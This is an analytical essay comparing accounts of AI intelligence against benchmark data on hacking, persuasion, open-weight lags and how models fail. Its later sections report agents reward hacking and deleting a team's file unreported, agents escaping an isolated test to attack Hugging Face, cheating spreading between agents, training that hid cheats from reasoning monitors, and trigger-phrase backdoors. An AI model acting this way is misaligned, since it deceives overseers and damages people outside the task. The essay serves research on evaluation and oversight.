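Realists think intelligence is one capacity. If they are right, a developer who has tested a model only on engineering can still make a good guess about its skill at persuasion. Models' abilities at hacking, biology and persuasion should also rise with their general scores, and two models with the same general score should be about equally good at each. Pluralists, who think there are many separate capacities, should expect some models to be far better at hacking, for example, than their general scores suggest, and others far worse.

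Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't imply either prediction, but anyone who uses a general score to decide which models need safeguards is relying on the realists' prediction. The developmental and ecological accounts lead to more specific expectations. If abilities depend on how a system learned them, they should improve fastest where developers have plenty of examples and can check the answers. If abilities depend on the setting, the same model should have very different effects in different settings.

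### The common factor in benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a common factor, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology therefore refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. If skill at one thing were no guide to skill at another, there would be no g, even if someone were good at fifty things. Krakauer applies the psychologists' method to AI, with 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

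Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did a similar analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The first such sum captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the main weights were fairly similar: 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a coding test and 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics test. So models that did well on the science questions usually did well at code and mathematics too. The second sum captured much less of the variation, and the rest looked like noise.

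A single number that captures half of the variation captures a lot, but the other half may include unexpected differences between models. The method finds variation that several benchmarks share. If no more than one benchmark tests an ability, models can differ greatly in it without producing a component that stands out from the noise. None of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight tests hacking or persuasion.

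Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as benchmarks of the same kind.

The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests and models. In 2023 Ilić found a single factor in one set of language models' scores, while Burnell and colleagues found three in a different set, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

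*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the first component as a general capability score and measured which safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many did, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. More capable models also did better on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. This supports the realists' prediction, though answering a question about a virus takes much less skill than growing one.

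### Why scores can rise together

Suppose mathematics and hacking are entirely separate abilities, but developers improve both every year. Company A puts slightly more effort into mathematics, and company B puts slightly more into hacking.

| Model | Mathematics | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 30 | 20 |
| B, year 1 | 20 | 30 |
| A, year 2 | 60 | 50 |
| B, year 2 | 50 | 60 |
| A, year 3 | 90 | 80 |
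| B, year 3 | 80 | 90 |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between mathematics and hacking scores is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at hacking. An evaluator who had time to examine only one of this year's models, and chose it by its mathematics score, would miss the one that is better at hacking.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from those of other tests.

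Even a correlation among models of the same age wouldn't prove that they have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve models by raising that ability, which improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world. The early large language models fit the deep world better, since they learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized programs at one language task after another.

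The second component of Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. It gave positive weights to tests of long tasks on a computer and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Claude is no longer weak at mathematics, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. The proof doesn't settle which world is the actual one, since Claude might have improved because of general progress or because Anthropic worked on mathematics in particular.

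The difference between the two worlds matters most for risk when a developer wants to keep one ability low. In the deep world, nobody can build an excellent programming assistant that is very bad at hacking. A developer in the contingent world could do so by leaving hacking out of the training, although a competitor or customer could later put it back in.

### What a general score averages

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The knowledge-work tests cover business projects, office software and long documents. The coding tests involve changing open-source programs and doing tasks in a command-line terminal. The science tests cover scientific work in a terminal and research-level problems, and the general tests consist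 of factual questions and very hard exam questions.

None of the nine tests is dedicated to hacking or persuasion. If a model became twice as good at hacking and no better at anything else, its Index score would stay about the same. But 5% of the score rewards models for not making up facts, so a model that went from 40% to 80% on that part would gain two points overall. That improvement is useful to customers but implies little about danger. On the office-software test, a model also gets no credit for a task if it breaks certain rules while doing it, so the Index measures a little propensity as well as capability.

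According to Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a general score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

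In October 2026 the two indexes disagreed about some of the best models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. But *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place on Epoch AI's index at 169, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Changing the weights can therefore change the ranking, as changing the reference machine did in Legg and Hutter's formula. The common factor keeps most of these disagreements small, but they occur among the most capable models, which evaluators most need to compare.

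### A leap in writing exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one scale, the Cyber ECI, and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

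Most of these tests measure how well a model can write an exploit, a method of attack that uses a known flaw in a program. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested whole attacks on simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

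The evidence is weaker for finding flaws in the first place. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and that much extra searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better than its predecessors. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So even hacking involves at least two skills, and the model's lead in one doesn't establish an equal lead in the other.

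Pluralists can count the seven-month lead in hacking as a success only if the model's general abilities were less far ahead. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos does not break the trend once you account for its larger size and the time that had passed. If a larger model is better at everything, its hacking will jump ahead along with its other abilities, as realists would expect.

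thezvi also thinks that hacking had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary", while other abilities probably had not. This is compatible with a single underlying ability, because different dangers can begin at different levels of it. Suppose that hacking becomes a serious danger at a general score of 160 and help with biological weapons at 175. A new model that scores 165 when its predecessor scored 155 makes hacking dangerous but not biology, even if both abilities improved by the same amount. A general score would be useful here only to someone who already knew both thresholds.

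By October the leading models again had similar scores. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 171 on the Cyber ECI. The two had also tied on the general index. Different companies trained them, so the matching scores are some evidence that hacking ability rises with general ability. But some of the scores are based on only a few tests, and two models can have the same overall score and different results on individual tests.

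### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. If all abilities rise together, these models should be as far behind the best closed ones in hacking as in everything else. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index on 3 December 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in hacking was six to seven months in October.

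The two estimates support the pluralists less clearly than they seem to, because they concern different models and use different indexes. Barry's is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did not come out until 4 November. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score, so the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed.

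Other estimates help separate the subject of a test from the way researchers measured the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives AISI's own estimate.

| Estimate | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
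| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The first and last rows are the fairest comparison because both use versions of Epoch AI's method. They differ by two or three months. But open-weight models were just as far behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture, so the lag may have less to do with hacking than with how familiar the tests are.

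*How far behind are open models?* supports this explanation. It finds a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and only four to six on public ones. Some of that difference could come from faults in the outside services that testers use to run open models on private questions. Still, the gap varies at least as much between private and public tests as it does between hacking and general ability. AISI also found a smaller gap on narrow hacking tasks than on long simulated attacks, so the length of a task matters as well as its subject.

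A model can also be dangerous even when it is far behind the best models. Programmers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to write working attacks on six versions of the web browser Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Closed models reached the same level half a year earlier, but that is little reassurance to Firefox's more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

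### Puzzles, break-ins and safety proposals

Some gaps between abilities are much larger than a few months. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, the games with unexplained rules, because the model had already solved an old problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. The Decoder reported that the same model did best on AISI's simulated network attack, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator who treated the games as a test of general intelligence would have badly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

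A model's score depends partly on the software around it. On one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's, which let it keep its earlier reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry notes forward, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with similar software by December.

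GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on the Cyber ECI, so the same model is now at the top in both puzzles and hacking. But hacking ability improved first. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could barely play the private games, and only weeks later Anthropic judged a model's hacking too dangerous for general release. Those models came from different companies, but GPT-5.6 Sol was a single model with both poor game scores and excellent hacking ability.

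Some systems probably also score high without having dangerous abilities. In the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, the best entry solved 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal attributes such gains partly to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt to each puzzle during the test. Teams built these entries for the puzzles, and there is no reason to expect them to be any good at breaking into a network.

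*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a less familiar test, produced the widest gap. Models chose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

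With only 92 pairs, random guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%. So the best model's 60% was barely distinguishable from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't show that its judgement is worse than chance. The human score of 77% is well above that range, but it also shows that the experts often disagree with one another, so a model with better judgement than theirs would not score 100% either. Still, a model near the top of the general rankings that could master unfamiliar games showed no sign of sharing the experts' judgement.

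The developmental account has a plausible explanation. Computers can check exploits, proofs and most programs, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts with reliable feedback. It may take a year to find out whether a research proposal was any good, and even then people may disagree. If this is the reason, models will improve quickly at attacking computers while remaining poor at judging which safety research would help. Developers who hope to hand some of that research over to AI can't see this difference in a general score.

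### Persuasion and its setting

Persuasion is a good test of how much the setting matters, because it depends on another person. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, which found AI more persuasive than debate champions, also found it nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion in a survey, because the donor gives up money.

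An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested how closely persuasiveness follows general ability by comparing 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and such methods mattered more than increasing the model's size. Size is only a rough stand-in for general ability, but the result suggests that, contrary to the realists' prediction, a mediocre model with the right training could be more persuasive than a better one.

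Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion by a chatbot in an experiment with 3,160 people. In the covert version, the chatbot argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

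Secrecy may not fully explain the difference. The open conversation stayed on the policy, whereas the hidden arguments could appear only after a user mentioned it, which people asking a chatbot for recipes may rarely do. For predicting harm, though, the exact cause matters less than the size of the difference. A score for the model, whether for general intelligence or for persuasion, does not show that one way of using it will have 21 times the effect of another.

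In this experiment, hidden influence over months was much weaker than open argument, although many people expect it to be more dangerous because its targets have no reason to resist. A small effect could still add up, because a chatbot's power, as opposed to its capability, depends on how many people it reaches. A one-point shift among 21 million users is as large in total as a 21-point shift among one million, and a popular chatbot reaches far more people than would agree to a debate.

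### Which predictions came true

Realists correctly predicted that scores on very different benchmarks would rise together. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also fit this prediction, since they tied in both general ability and hacking. But the prediction was fairly likely to come true anyway, because developers who worked on every ability separately would have produced much the same correlations.

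Pluralists can point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was excellent at hacking and poor at unfamiliar games, and to the results on safety proposals. But their prediction was also hard to get wrong, because almost any two abilities will diverge a little and pluralism doesn't specify which ones or by how much. The open-weight gaps are too sensitive to dates and types of test to give either side much support, though they at first seem to favour pluralism.

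Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to check whether the general component correlates with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models can't have practised. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. *TASTE* comes close to such a benchmark, and its results are evidence against a single ability that carries over to everything. However, 92 pairs are too few to support a strong conclusion, and one failure doesn't rule out a common factor that covers most other tasks.

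The more specific expectations did better. The developmental account explains, mostly after the fact, why mathematics, code and exploits improved together while judgement about research did not. The ecological account fits the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, which differ by 37 percentage points because of the surrounding software. It also fits the contrast between hidden and open persuasion, though it would not have predicted that open persuasion would work better.

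Neither realism nor pluralism predicted that hacking would be the first ability to make a company hold back a model in 2026, or how far ahead of the trend that model would be. Neither view explains how much skill is enough to do serious harm. Researchers had a model half a year behind the best write attacks on Firefox, and found that it was skilled enough to do serious harm there.

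## Which account predicts how AI systems fail?

A model that can write working attacks on Firefox may never attack anyone. If it does go wrong, it might pursue a bad goal consistently and competently, cheat on tasks wherever it can, or do something senseless. Each of these failures calls for different precautions, and the accounts of intelligence differ on which to expect.

Under optimization-power definitions, a capable system reliably achieves what it aims for, so most of its failures should come from achieving something nobody wanted. Many should be cases of specification gaming, in which the system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A stronger optimizer should find more loopholes and keep using the best one it has found.

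The ecological account suggests that failures will depend on the setting, so a model might behave well in one company and badly in another. On the developmental account, failures should reflect training. Two equally skilled models may fail differently if they learned in different ways, and a habit learned on one task may appear in an unrelated one. The accounts could all be true of the same system, which might learn in training to look for loopholes and then find them only in some settings. But they differ on whether a developer should check the objective, the deployment or the training data first.

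### Splitting error in two

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail consistently. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence in 2023, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour is less well described by a single goal. If the theory holds for AI, the failures of very capable systems will look more like industrial accidents than the work of a determined opponent.

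The method comes from statistics. A researcher puts the same question to a model many times and divides its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that replies 90 three times has a mean squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that replies 90, 100 and 110 has an error of about 67, all of it from variance, because its average is exactly right. Error-incoherence is the inconsistent share:

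error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions ÷ error summed over all questions

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

To estimate variance, Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only the random sampling of its output and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They normally took at least 30 samples per question. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times instead. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes.

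Hägele and colleagues tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software faults (SWE-bench). For each repair, they recorded which automatic checks it passed. They also asked the models questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected, both with multiple-choice answers and without. No answer counts as correct in the open version, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured only how much the replies varied.

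### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be because harder questions prompt longer reasoning. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

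A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself may not cause the incoherence. A model may ramble because its reasoning has already gone wrong, while a larger budget gives it room to go back and correct mistakes.

When asked a question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample. Instrumental convergence suggests that a capable agent with a settled goal would prefer to stay on, but these answers showed no settled preference either way. However, Sonnet 4 was only answering a question and had no access to an off switch.

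Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, and they apparently learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it.

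The study also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. This may reflect how people judge others more than it reflects intelligence, since outsiders often find it hard to follow the actions of a clever person or a large institution.

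The inconsistent share of a model's error can rise even when its total error falls substantially. For example, an old model might have an error of 20%, of which 25% is inconsistent, while its successor has an error of 10%, of which 60% is inconsistent.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 20% | 10% |
| Inconsistent share | 25% | 60% |
| Consistent error | 15% | 4% |
| Inconsistent error | 5% | 6% |

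The inconsistent share of error more than doubled, mostly because consistent error fell. Inconsistent error itself rose by only one percentage point. The new model would look much better to someone worried about systematic pursuit of a wrong goal, and slightly worse to someone worried about accidents.

Averaging several attempts would help with the accidents. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. With groups of four, the new model's inconsistent error would fall from 6% to 1.5%, and its total error would be 5.5%. Averaging works for answers but rarely for actions, because an agent that deletes a patient's record in one of four attempts can't restore it with the other three.

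If a thousand hospitals use the same model, a consistent error affects the same kind of patient in all of them, and running the model again produces the same error. An inconsistent error harms a patient here and there, and a second run will often expose it. So even if most of the remaining error is inconsistent, the consistent 4% may deserve more attention than the inconsistent 6%.

### Bias without a goal, and a goal without bias

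Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the sign of a misaligned goal, but ignorance can also cause bias, and the score doesn't separate the two. A model that knows nothing about a question and always gives each of four options a 25% chance is perfectly consistent, so the formula counts its whole error as bias, even though the model isn't pursuing any goal.

Variance also doesn't rule out a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night still wants the same thing. The software test has this problem because a model with one steady aim could write different faulty repairs that fail different checks. To detect the aim, a researcher has to know which outcomes to group together, and not knowing this is part of what keeps a goal hidden.

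Measuring bias also requires a known right answer, because bias is a distance from a target. The study is therefore limited to tasks with clear objectives, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the objectives in their tasks were badly specified. They divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They worry that where objectives are poorly specified, the second gap would become the main source of error as the others shrink. Specification gaming belongs to that second gap, so the study offers little evidence against it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking, developers' usual name for specification gaming by trained models, becomes relatively more important.

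The models tested all date from 2025. Current agents complete long software projects, which would be hard if their mistakes piled up. They run their own code and fix what fails, and Hägele and colleagues expect such error correction to make failures more consistent. It is unclear whether the link between length and inconsistency still holds in current agents. The models' overall improvement doesn't settle this, because the inconsistency score is based only on the errors that remain.

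### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is easier to observe than a hidden goal. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software components. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, then finishes without reporting it.

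| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are quite uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between 4% and 63% is too large for any plausible error to explain.

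Some of the most capable models cheated least in these tests, whereas they should cheat most if stronger optimizers find and use more loopholes. Lower general ability doesn't explain the higher cheating rates well either. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 was only a few points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on the Intelligence Index, but the Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's tests cheated about two to five times as often as Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than Astra but hardly cheats more. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

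Cheating rates that cluster by company and drop between releases suggest that developers' training choices matter a great deal, as the developmental account would predict. But outsiders don't know what those choices were, and there are other explanations. A model that can do the job honestly has less reason to cheat. A capable model may also recognize a test and behave better during it, or cheat in ways the testers miss.

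The last possibility is hard to exclude because people and AI judges both overlook some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. The planted loopholes also let researchers test whether a warning in the prompt prevents only the tricks it mentions or unfamiliar ones as well.

An average rate also doesn't show whether an agent cheats consistently. Gemini 4 Neon's 8% could mean that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or that it has an 8% chance of cheating in each. If cheating counts as an error of 1 and honest work as 0, a scenario where the model cheats with probability p has an error of p, made up of a bias² of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 0 in the first case and 92% in the second. The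 first case would suggest that something about those two scenarios leads to cheating, which a developer could find and fix.

The formula also makes any rare failure look incoherent. An agent that cheats once in a thousand runs of a scenario has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, whether it cheats at random or waits until nobody is looking. Hägele and colleagues' result about longer reasoning doesn't come from this effect, since accuracy hardly differed between the longer and shorter attempts. But their measure will almost always give rare, serious misbehaviour a high score.

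Other testers have found cheating widespread. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In some of these, a model must follow a permitted route to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. This figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the task requires breaking into systems, and a clever attack can be hard to distinguish from a forbidden one.

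NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related form of cheating in which an agent looks up information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. It warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. The optimization account makes the same prediction but leaves out this sensible condition. A model's ability determines which loopholes it can find, but whether it uses them depends on something else.

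### Agents that left the test

An incident in July 2026 fits the optimization account better than any table of rates does. OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on computers meant to have no outside connection. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers.

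Müller and Cannon doubted that a Go program could look far enough beyond its game to rob a bank without also questioning whether winning mattered. The ExploitGym agents went beyond their assigned task and attacked a real company for the sake of a score. They had apparently learned that they could use an outside system to get a better result, and nothing in their conduct suggests that any of them weighed that result against the damage.

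Still, these were hacking agents taking a hacking test with hacking tools. An incident like this shows what such agents can do under strong pressure to score well, but not how an agent that books flights will behave.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. Nobody verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions for 17.2% and reward hacking for only 6.0%. About four in five incidents did little or no lasting damage, while 3.4% caused severe harm.

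User complaints may understate how serious a problem reward hacking is outside the laboratory, because users complain about what they notice. A user will quickly notice that an agent has rewritten three extra files, but may not notice that it faked a result to make a test pass, because the work looks finished.

### Cheating as a local custom

The ecological account predicts failures best when researchers change an agent's surroundings without changing the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

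When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated more after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

An optimizer would also copy a teammate's successful cheat, because the success is evidence that the cheat works. But if agents cheated only to get their work accepted, seeing a cheat rejected should deter them. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents did copy accepted cheats more often, so acceptance had some influence. Much of the behaviour nevertheless looks like imitation, which Yiu and colleagues would expect from systems that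 learned from what people write.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents were given a different problem and an empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Clearing the record wasn't enough to restore honest behaviour, because the agents' recent history still influenced them.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on testing agents one at a time. A rate such as Gray Swan's 0.8% describes an agent in Gray Swan's scenarios, which may not resemble a company's shared project with a thousand copies working on it. It is also a problem for developers who plan to catch and reject cheats, because other agents may already have read the rejected work.

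### Pressure on written reasoning

Many developers hope to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In October 2026, Google described a small training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). None of Google's released models came from this run.

During training, terms connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the terms would have seen a large improvement and missed both increases. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning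 caused the drop in mentions.

Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, 11 of them silently. If cheating grew by the same 26% as its telltale features, there would be 126 cheats at the end, about 46 of them silent. A monitor relying on the written reasoning would then miss about four times as many cheats as at the start.

This is a clear case of optimizing a measure at the expense of what it was meant to measure, and the optimization account is most useful here. Anyone who knew that training was acting on the reasoning as well as the solutions could have predicted roughly what would happen, without assuming that the model wanted to deceive anyone. Gradient descent was the optimizer, and it strengthened whatever earned a better score. If writing openly about cheating lowers the score, a model that keeps cheating can most easily improve its score by no longer writing about it.

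### Insecure code and its after-effects

The optimization account fits less well with a series of experiments that began in February 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about morality, politics or the future of AI.

The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers, it gave malicious advice, expressed a wish to dominate people or said something similarly hostile. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment because training on a narrow subject had changed the model's behaviour far outside that subject.

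The most informative comparison kept the flawed code but changed the request. In the new training examples, the user explained that the code was for a computer security class. A model trained on these wrote equally insecure code but showed no broad hostility. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The trained model was hostile only when that phrase appeared, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have judged it safe.

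Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They examined the models' internal activity and found a pattern linked to morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made hostile answers more or less common. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore it. The model had behaved as if a flawed answer without a warning indicated the kind of character it was supposed to play.

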